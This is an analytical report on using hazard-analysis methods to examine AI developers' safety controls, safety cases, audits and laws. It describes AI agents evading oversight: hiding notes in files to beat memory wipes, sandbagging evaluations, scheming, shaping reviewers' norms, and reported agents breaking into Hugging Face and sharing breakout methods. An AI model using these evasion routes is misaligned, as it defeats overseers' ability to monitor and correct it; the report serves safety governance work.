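AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined the companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (published documents about a model's abilities and risks) with legal requirements. The result had 15 controllers. Five were AI systems, such as the monitors that watch the agent. Four were other automatic safeguards, such as the sandbox, and six were people or teams.

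The researchers recorded the links between controllers and processes in a table of 21 rows, noting whether the sources stated, implied or omitted each part of a loop. They did not count an omission as a gap if the practice was so common in the industry that any company would have it. They also planned a second pass using outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, to judge whether developers meet the resulting requirements in practice. They give no totals for those judgements, and their main findings concern what is in the documents.

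The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe day-to-day safeguards in detail, and the open questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of new code. They give much less detail about who makes and maintains the rules, and four control actions have no named owner.

| Control action | Why it needs an owner |
|---|---|
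| Keep the rules on what the model may access up to date | The model's access to sensitive systems can grow over time. |
| Assess catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarise it every quarter | SB 53, the California law, requires this. |
| Pause or restrict a model, or give its work to people or to a weaker model that the company trusts | The company may lose confidence in a model that is already in use. |
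| Report safety incidents to the regulator | SB 53 sets deadlines for this. |

The same problem affects four safeguards that do have a named operator: access controls, sandboxes, lists of permitted commands and automatic tests of security-related code. The documents describe how each safeguard enforces its rules, but not who writes those rules. A sandbox could work perfectly while changes to its rules gave the agent access to more and more of the company's systems. Code reviewers might not notice, because they look at one change at a time and no single change would look serious.

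Another gap concerns early access. An executive in charge of safety may let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit is complete, but the researchers could not find anyone with the power to narrow that access. The gap is only partial, because their table also gives the executive authority over "scaling decisions", which include restricting how widely the company deploys a model. The documents therefore name someone who can limit deployment as part of a general decision, but no one who can respond to a problem by withdrawing a model that staff are already using.

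A gap in public documents may not be a gap in practice. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have assigned each of these jobs without saying so publicly. Combining several companies' documents also makes it hard to draw conclusions about any one of them. If one company names an owner for a job and another does not, the combined description looks complete, although the second company's documents still have a gap.

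Since the study, OpenAI has publicly assigned at least part of the power to pause. Under its August 2026 rule, teams must pause an activity if they cannot quickly show that a serious alert is false.

### Stopping an agent too late

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the company to three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer who uses the agent, and the agent itself. They examined seven commands, including the safety team's command to stop a running copy of the agent. An AI model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers say were independently checked, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

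Many of the scenarios involve delay. The safety team might recognise the danger but have to wait for an internal procedure before acting, or a warning in the company's systems might sit in a queue or get lost before reaching the team. In both cases the stop command would work, but the agent would already have done the harm.

Stopping the agent may not be enough by then. If its code has already gone into the company's software, automatic systems may have picked it up and passed it on. The team would have to find and reverse those effects as well.

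Figures from the developers show why delay is a concern. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but it reviews each interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. In five months, this monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. At Anthropic, people review around 30 summaries of agent activity a week, and agents often work on tasks for hours or a whole day.

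The researchers also found reasons nobody might act at all. The safety team could assume that someone else was dealing with the problem. Staff could stop taking a type of alert seriously after many harmless cases, or hesitate because stopping the agent would hurt them or the company. This last reason resembles the pressure in Mylius's scenario. The two studies are not fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues thank Mylius for comments, and one of them, Sean Fillingham, also worked on the prompts with Barrett.

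In the September 2026 incident at OpenAI, a training run continued long after a person had acknowledged the alert. This gives some support to the finding about delay, but the incident did not involve a coding agent at work, and one case is little evidence of how common such delays are.

### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

A company could give every job an owner and respond quickly to every alert, and its safeguards might still get weaker. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to look for ways this could happen. The analyst begins by dividing the work into activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describes each one under up to six headings:

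- **Input:** what starts the activity, or what it works on.
- **Output:** what it produces.
- **Precondition:** what must be true before it can start.
- **Resource:** what it uses, such as computing power or staff time.
- **Control:** the rules or supervision that guide it.
- **Time:** any limits on when it happens or how long it takes.

The analyst then looks for links, where the output of one activity is the input, control or other requirement of another. Next, the analyst asks how the quality and timing of each output vary in normal work. Finally, the analyst considers what could happen if several activities varied at once, each still within acceptable limits. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance.

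In the researchers' model, an engineer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes and runs code. Reviewers and automatic tests determine whether the code is accepted, while a monitoring team assesses the agent's activity. Two other activities, providing the computers and setting the company's policies, support these four.

Each activity varies from day to day. An engineer may give detailed instructions or a hurried sentence. A reviewer may examine the code closely or skim it, and the monitor's risk score may arrive before or after the reviewer has decided. On most days, a weakness in one place doesn't matter because somebody notices the problem elsewhere, but a hurried instruction, a skimmed review and a late risk score could coincide.

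The researchers describe four patterns. In the first, which they call correlated control drift, the company weakens several safeguards for the same reasons. Staff grant more exceptions to the access rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. The review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible on its own, but they all happen because staff want to work faster, are tired of false alarms and increasingly trust the agent.

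To see how much this could matter, suppose that three independent safeguards each miss one problem in ten. All three would miss the same problem once in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each missed three in ten instead, all three would miss it 27 times in 1,000 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Each safeguard would miss three times as many problems, but the company would miss 27 times as many. If the safeguards also shared blind spots, the company would miss even more.

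Drift could also turn the gaps in the documents into practical problems. If nobody is responsible for a sandbox's rules, it is not anyone's job to notice when they have become too loose.

Another pattern is the sudden mismatch in the earlier coding model example, in which a company replaces its model but keeps the monitoring settings for the old one.

In the third pattern, the agent gradually changes the standard by which people judge its work. It writes code, tests and documentation that it reads as background for its next task and that reviewers use to decide what looks normal. Suppose the agent often treats a security check as unnecessary. After some months, much of the company's code might lack the check and the agent's own tests might accept code without it, so a new reviewer would see nothing unusual.

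The last pattern concerns the explanation that an agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code does what the agent intended, but never ask whether the intention was right. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time, but they did not test the idea on reviewers. A developer could test it by giving some of its reviewers the code without the explanation and comparing how many planted faults each group found.

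None of the four patterns requires the agent to be deceptive, but all of them are still hypotheses. FRAM is a method for observing how people actually work, and the researchers had access only to published descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They also had to adapt the method, because it normally treats technology as predictable, and an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's. An AI model helped suggest candidate patterns, which may have influenced which ones the researchers considered. They did not rank the results of any of the three methods by likelihood or severity, because outsiders lack the necessary records.

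The researchers also rejected two patterns. They rejected one, in which the agent leaked data as a side effect of other work, because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They rejected the other, a decline in the systems that run the controls, because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management. A developer that used FRAM on its own operations would have to sort patterns in the same way, but with better information about which safeguards actually work.

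## What would it add to company safety frameworks and safety cases?

Frontier developers already have processes for deciding which risks to prepare for, and some have started writing safety cases. A hazard analysis would be worth adding only if it found problems those processes miss, or made the results easier to check and update.

### How developers choose their risks now

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and explain how a model might cause them. At a minimum, the reports cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's own experts make the assessment, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling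 Officer approve it. The rules for these reports don't name a method for finding the risks.

Google DeepMind (2025) has said that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the framework as a five-stage process that begins with identifying risks. Google builds the framework mainly around critical capability levels, each defined as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route.

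OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a "structured risk assessment process". The company tracks a capability if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, adds that the company draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI.

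Mylius found in 2025 that no frontier developer described a systematic method for identifying hazards, and this still seems true of what the companies say in public. Google DeepMind and OpenAI summarize their processes without naming such a method, although a summary could leave it out. The words "systematic" and "structured" suggest something more orderly than a workshop, but they don't let an outsider check whether a list of risks is complete.

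All three companies also organise their frameworks largely around capabilities, and a list of capabilities would not include a safety team that lacks the authority to stop a model. The company might address this problem elsewhere, such as in its governance rules, but nothing would connect the problem to the harm it could cause.

### Links in both directions

Mylius lists 14 parts of developers' safety processes that could use the results of an STPA, and 14 that could supply information to one. Thirteen are on both lists. Safety cases only receive results, and incident reports only supply information. These are some of the links:

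| Part of the process | What STPA could give it | What it could give STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Scenarios that depend on a model's abilities, which show where to set a threshold | Contexts in which a command would be unsafe |
| Model evaluations | Limits on the model that the safeguards rely on, which testers can check | Results that correct people's beliefs about the model |
| Monitoring | Gaps in feedback that a monitor could fill | Feedback for the people in charge |
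| Emergency procedures | Commands that nobody gives, or gives in time | New commands to analyse |
| Incident reports | (none listed) | Evidence for or against the causes in the scenarios |

Mylius describes each link in one line and recommends that researchers work through them in detail. The links on thresholds and emergency procedures show what that work would involve.

### From a scenario to a threshold

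In the system Mylius analysed, the company wipes the AI agent's memory between tasks so that the agent can't build up a plan over several sessions. In one loss scenario, the agent gets around this by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit and reading them later. The automatic code review misses the changes because it does not look for patterns of small, frequent edits.

The scenario depends on a specific ability, so the company can set a threshold for it. Suppose an agent would need 1,000 characters of notes to plan a theft, and the company cleans its files after every 100 sessions, which destroys any hidden text. The agent would have to hide an average of at least 10 characters per session.

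1,000 characters ÷ 100 sessions = 10 characters per session

The company can then design an evaluation in which testers give the agent a secret in one session, wipe its memory, and ask for the secret in the next, with the real code review running. If the agent saves four characters per session, it could save 400 in the 100 sessions between cleanings, which is too few to require action. If a later model saves 15 per session, it could save 1,500, and the company would have to act. Cleaning the files after every 50 sessions would reduce the total to 750.

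The figures are invented, but they show that the threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model. Google's framework has a level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness", which covers this kind of ability in general. A company would still need to know which of its safeguards a stealthy model could get around, and how stealthy the model would have to be.

The test result also goes back into the analysis. The staff who run the safeguards believed that the agent forgot everything between sessions. Even a result of four characters proves them wrong, so any other safeguard that relies on that belief needs to be reviewed. The result could also be too low, because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the abilities it is still learning to evaluate.

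### From an incident to an emergency procedure

The command to halt a training run is an example of the second link. One unsafe outcome could be that nobody gives the command after a serious alert, possibly because staff expect the run to stop by itself. Something like this happened in OpenAI's September 2026 incident.

Analysts who had written down this scenario beforehand would have asked for a named person to stop the run if the automatic halt fails, and for a way of stopping that works on every run. OpenAI's Control Room now provides a way of stopping every run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research job having its own way to shut down.

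The new system then becomes part of the analysis, because its halt command could itself be unsafe. The analysts would ask who may give the command at night and who may restart the job afterwards. If the company's AI monitors run on the same infrastructure, a careless halt might switch them off too. The original scenario, in which an automatic halt confuses staff, has now happened at a leading developer, which is a good reason for other companies to check for it early.

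### Building a safety case from the analysis

A safety framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope sets out the system and how people will use it, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Buhl and colleagues stress that a developer must show that it followed its framework and also explain why following it makes the system safe enough, including why it chose the framework's thresholds.

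Mylius shows how the results of an STPA could supply much of this argument, adapting a method that Ahlbrecht and colleagues published in 2024. Each entry in the analysis becomes a claim, and the claims below it are the reasons for believing it. For the hypothetical company with the new coding model, one line of argument would run as follows:

| STPA entry | Claim in the safety case |
|---|---|
| System and its use | Engineers can safely use this version of the model with the present monitor and sandbox. |
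| Losses | Outsiders do not obtain the code, the company keeps control of its systems, and the model does not damage anyone else's. |
| Hazard | The safeguards match what the model can do. |
| Control action | If they stop matching, the company withdraws access to the model. |
| Unsafe control action | The withdrawal does not come too late. |
| Loss scenario | A dangerous test result can't sit unread in the file for the public launch. |
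| Evidence | In trials, dummy test results reached the duty engineer within 30 minutes. |

A full case would have many such lines, since each loss has several hazards and each command can go wrong in several ways.

The structure helps most when something changes. Suppose the company decides to let the model use the live internet, and the time the model would need to steal the code falls from four hours to 40 minutes. The company's time limits add up to 61 minutes, so it would withdraw access 21 minutes too late. The trial results are still accurate, but they no longer show that the company would act in time. A reviewer can follow the links upwards and see that the claims about the hazard and all three losses now lack support. The rule that permission lapses when the model changes is unaffected, so nobody needs to test it again.

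But the links lead only to existing entries. With internet access, the model can also send requests to websites, and the old diagram has no arrow for that. The analysts would have to redraw that part and ask the four questions about the new command.

A careful safety case would include a claim that the lists of losses and hazards are complete, with evidence such as a comparison with a separate team's analysis.

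Some objectives also require numbers that STPA can't supply. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million a year. Trials like those in the table can't show on their own that a risk is below that threshold. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Several independent safeguards together could have a much lower failure rate than any one of them, but the company would need evidence that they were independent.

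### What OpenAI has said about its safety cases

OpenAI has gone from proposing safety cases to saying it uses them. The guidelines it published in September 2026 cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI doubted that it could make the cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of AI capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought following them fully would put the company far ahead of current practice.

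By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A model goes through one safety review before staff use it and another before public release. Because the company relies on different safeguards at each stage, the safety argument may depend mostly on the claim that the sandbox contains the model during training, and very little on that claim after release.

OpenAI does sometimes decide against releasing a model. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

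Four outside groups are now examining OpenAI's models and safeguards, in work that the company describes as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
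- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

All four concern the models or the company's ability to detect what the models do. A safety case built from an STPA would add claims about what happens after detection, such as that an alert reaches a person with the authority and time to stop the model. OpenAI's guidelines cover operational practices, so its safety cases may already include claims like these.

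### When responsibilities move

Changes to a company's staff can undermine a safety case as much as changes to its models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the denial, and adds that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputes that the work has been divided by subject.

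An analyst would start by finding every entry that names the Preparedness team as the controller, the owner of a requirement or the recipient of a warning. Each entry needs to name a new person or team. Otherwise the job has no owner, like those that Carlucci and colleagues found.

The analyst would then check whether the new controllers coordinate. Suppose a model knows only a moderate amount of biology but can break into a laboratory's computers and copy unpublished research. The biology lead might judge that the model knows too little to be dangerous, while the cyber lead treats the break-in like any other theft. Each would have done their job without assessing the danger of the two abilities combined.

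Constantin concludes that no single team now has a complete view. But Jain, to whom all three leaders report, might have one, and so might the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. The analyst would need to know whether the three assessments arrive together and whether anyone's job includes looking for risks that cross team boundaries. The new arrangement might be safer if the specialists now hear about problems sooner. A control diagram can't show whether it is safer, but comparing diagrams of the old and new arrangements would show which questions to ask before the change takes effect. Only people inside OpenAI could draw both diagrams. Until its denial, the company had not publicly named the executive in charge of this work.

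### Should the effort go to a few catastrophic risks?

Some people would rather developers concentrated on a few "tripwires", abilities so dangerous that a model with them needs much stronger safeguards. Mylius cites a 2024 proposal of this kind by Holden Karnofsky, and companies take a similar approach. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". On this view, a method that aims to find every hazard could bury the worst ones in a long list of lesser ones.

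The length of the list is a problem. Mylius numbers the control actions up to at least 24, and asking four questions about each gives up to 96 questions for a single hazard. Covering all 18 hazards separately would take up to 1,728 questions.

Mylius answers that analysts don't have to cover them all. They can choose one catastrophic loss and, at step three, keep only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. They would still need a detailed control diagram, but would then have far fewer unsafe control actions to write scenarios for.

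This seems a good answer for a company that has already chosen its tripwires. A narrow analysis can still find ordinary causes of a catastrophic loss, such as a committee that meets only on Thursdays. It helps less in choosing the tripwires, because analysts who look at only one loss won't discover others they should worry about. Companies do revise their choices. Google's April update, for example, added levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Companies could check their choices without answering 1,728 questions by occasionally doing a broad analysis limited to the first two steps.

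### What if no company can make a strong safety case?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, argued in January 2025 that if very powerful AI arrives soon, AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases, which would leave little doubt that the developer had dealt with every significant risk. According to Mylius's summary, Greenblatt argues that companies would struggle to achieve good enough security and to deal with scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. If Greenblatt is right, a better method of building safety cases may not matter much, because the hardest claims would still lack evidence.

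The companies' statements partly support this argument. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. But it says it can't commit to following all its recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might overtake it. It promises instead to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant.

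Mylius replies that a company that goes ahead without a high-assurance case still has to judge how much risk it is taking, and would judge better with a good list of loss scenarios. Some of the problems on that list would also be easy to fix. For example, a company can decide in an afternoon who has the authority to withdraw a model, even if it is far from solving scheming.

The reply is weaker where the evidence itself is in doubt. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate the results. An STPA can include that possibility as a scenario and identify every claim that depends on a model's honesty. If most of the claims in a safety case depend on it, the company will know where its argument is weakest but will still need another way to find out whether the model is honest.

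## What could it give auditors and regulators?

Even with a careful safety case, a developer has to persuade people who can't see inside the company. Regulators in Europe and the United States have begun to collect documents about how developers find and manage risks, and some researchers want independent auditors to check whether those documents are accurate. A hazard analysis could show regulators and auditors which people, commands and records to ask about.

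### What the law requires

The most detailed duties are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

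The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers must always consider four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks, and develop scenarios for each one. They then model the risk by specifying the pathways that could lead to it, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

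The chapter requires modelling methods that are at least "state of the art" but doesn't name any. A developer could use STPA, a fault tree or a bow tie, and would have to justify the choice if the European AI Office asked. STPA would suit the work on scenarios and pathways but would not provide the probability estimate, though the chapter accepts a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of a number.

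A hazard analysis could also help with the duty to define who is responsible for managing risk. Under the chapter, a company is presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. This separation might help in a case like Mylius's scenario, in which research leaders resist a shutdown. But the responsibilities are broad, such as oversight and assurance, so a company could assign all of them and still have nobody with the authority to withdraw a model on a Sunday night. An analysis of individual control actions should reveal that gap.

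California's SB 53 leaves developers less to identify because the Act defines catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, but they don't have to explain how they searched for dangers.

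A hazard analysis would be more useful for two other parts of the framework, which describe the company's internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53 does not name a method of analysis either, but it requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices. A company could therefore cite the STPA standard that the engineering body SAE International published in 2025. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote STPA into its framework would have to carry it out. Some companies might leave STPA out for that reason.

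New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, summarises the duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. Davis Polk's summary includes no required method for finding hazards, and a hazard analysis would probably help with the same duties as in California.

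One difference in New York is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use that power to ask for more detail about who controls what.

### Standards written for simpler AI

A duty to follow standards or use state-of-the-art methods is only as useful as the standards and methods available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, found that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks. One of these is ISO 42001, which OpenAI lists among the standards it draws on. An organisation following it works out its role, such as producer, provider or customer. A frontier developer may have several of these roles at once,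 and other companies may adapt its model for purposes it never considered.

The review also describes problems with how companies identify risks. Many frontier safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less attention to the tools it can use and the setting in which people use it. Lists of known risks can seem complete when they aren't, and incident databases may contain the cases that attracted the most publicity instead of the most likely or severe ones.

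Established techniques such as HAZOP and FMEA have difficulties too, because engineers developed them for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave open how to find risks that arise from complex interactions. Engineers designed STPA for such risks, so it is a possible answer, but the review does not include it among the techniques it discusses for identifying sources of risk. The review deliberately avoids recommending solutions.

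Even a good hazard analysis would leave unsolved another problem raised in the review. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how well a safeguard works and when it is likely to fail, but many AI safeguards are too new for that. A control diagram can show an auditor that a monitor exists and who receives its alerts, but not how many attacks the monitor misses.

### What an auditor could check

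An auditor could turn the control structure into a checklist with one row for each control action, such as the command to halt a model.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody owns the command | The written authority, followed by an unannounced phone call to that person at night | Two managers each think the other is on call |
| The owner receives the necessary information | Past alerts and test results, traced from their source to the owner | The owner learned of a serious test result from a monthly summary |
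| The owner has enough time to act | Times of past alerts and responses, compared with the fastest plausible harm | Responses are quick on weekdays but slow at weekends |

The first check would settle some questions that Carlucci and colleagues could not answer from public documents, such as who may pause a model that staff are already using.

The third check needs individual records, because an average can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose a company had 40 serious alerts in six months. It stopped the activity after 20 minutes in 36 cases and after six hours in the other four. The average would be 54 minutes.

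(36 × 20 + 4 × 360) ÷ 40 = 54 minutes on average

If the model could cause serious harm in two hours, the company would have been four hours too late in one case out of ten, even though its average of 54 minutes would look safe.

The auditor shouldn't rely only on the company's diagram. If engineers often lend each other their logins, for example, the company's diagram probably won't show it, and every row of the checklist could pass while people use the model without permission. It would be better to draw a second diagram from interviews with staff and ask about every difference between the two.

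### How deep should an audit go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for such audits. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards.

They argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. For instance, an auditor might find that the main public product is well protected and never look at an internal tool with much wider permissions. Safe components can also be unsafe in combination. The auditor therefore has to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including how clearly it assigns responsibility.

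Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine these findings into one picture of the company's risk. A control structure could provide part of that picture by connecting a weakness in a model, a gap in the monitoring and an absent manager to the same possible loss.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The third column below applies those levels to a control structure.

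| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could learn about the controls | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system, an organisation chart and key staff | Whether each control action has an owner on paper | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months, with safety cases, decision records, past incidents and wider interviews | Whether warnings reached the right people in time, in a sample of cases | Problems outside the sample, or deliberate concealment |
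| 3: High | Several years, with access to any system or decision and continuous monitoring | Whether the controls keep working as models and staff change | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Whether the controls work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

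Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 could be achieved in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

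Much of the value of a control structure would therefore depend on reaching level 2. At level 1, an auditor could confirm that a company has named someone to halt a model, but would be unlikely to find out whether that person gets the alerts. An auditor at level 2 cannot trace every alert in a few months, but the hazard analysis could help them choose what to sample, because its links show which controls help prevent the worst losses.

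### Does the control still work?

Carlucci and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that regulators might require. Structural information shows whether a control exists, who has authority over it and what feedback that person gets. A company could provide this in a sufficiently detailed description. Operational information shows whether the control still works as the company's models, staff and workload change, so the company has to measure it repeatedly.

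| Safeguard | Structural fact | Operational measures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A named team receives alerts about the agent's activity | The share of activity monitored, and the time from an alert to an intervention |
| Code review | A person must approve each change | The number of changes compared with the reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews |
| Sandbox and access rules | A named manager must approve exceptions | The number of exceptions, and how long each has been open |

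Code review shows why both kinds matter. Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day for reviews, or 3,600 minutes between them, and the company's agents submit 240 changes a day. Each change gets an average of 15 minutes. A year later the agents submit 960 changes a day, and the same ten reviewers have less than four minutes for each. A person still approves every change, so the structural fact is the same, but the reviews are probably much less thorough.

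Operational measures can mislead too. A company could reduce the average time from alert to intervention by making its monitor less sensitive, so that only the most obvious cases raised an alert. An auditor would need to look at several measures together, and could plant test alerts and faulty code to see whether anyone noticed.

Carlucci and colleagues say that current AI regulation does not generally require this kind of information. The EU chapter comes closest. Developers who follow it must evaluate whether their safety measures work as planned and how likely that is to change. They must also usually update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. But the chapter does not require figures such as the number of open exceptions to the sandbox rules.

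### Who should see the results?

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish because it would help an attacker, such as which activities a monitor ignores or that the company responds slowly at weekends. The company's own AI agents might also find it useful. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their safeguards. A company would therefore have to protect a detailed list of weaknesses even from systems on its own network.

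The researchers propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would get summaries or redacted figures, while a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would get the full operational data in confidence. For example, a public report might give the percentage of serious alerts that the company handled within its time limit, and the auditor would see the time of each one.

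Existing laws separate public and confidential information in a similar way. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. Companies also send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which the public can't obtain through a records request. In the EU, developers who sign the Code give the AI Office a nearly unredacted report on each model and, where necessary to manage the risks, publish a summary. The two-tier proposal would add operational data and an auditor to examine it. Californian officials receive only a summary of a company's assessment, which would be hard to check without the underlying records.

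Trade secrecy seems a weak reason to refuse an auditor access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest methods from those fields, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, having them use monitored devices, or splitting the work so that each auditor sees only part of it. Security is a stronger objection. An auditor with records from several developers would know the weaknesses of all of them and could become a target for spies.

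This risk is a reason to limit how much operational data leaves the company, but much of the structural information could be public. For example, publishing the job title of the person with authority to halt a model would do little to help an attacker, and would let outsiders see that someone is responsible for that decision.

### Incidents before release

Regulators also need to know when controls have failed. Under the EU chapter, a developer must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The final report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. A control structure could also show who received the warnings, what they believed and whether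 they had the authority to act.

It is unclear how far these duties apply to a model that a company is still testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and its incident reporting duties apply to companies whose models are already on the market. The model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as normal operations.

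The Code of Practice offers a partial answer. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the chapter defines to include development before release. This suggests that a signatory should report a serious breach during testing. But the Code is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and it probably could not create a legal duty where the Act has an exemption. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify this in the Code, in guidance or through a separate reporting system.

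SB 53 doesn't limit incident reports to released models, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. But the threshold for reporting is high. If nobody is hurt and there is no catastrophic damage, an incident counts only if the model used deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

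In both places, the deadline also depends on the company noticing the problem. The EU time limits start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's usual 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face case, according to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect that the agents were sharing ways to break out, and an unrelated outage brought this to light about two months later. A company with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still leave regulators uninformed for months. An auditor who tested the feedback before an incident could find the weakness sooner.

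### If regulators had stronger powers

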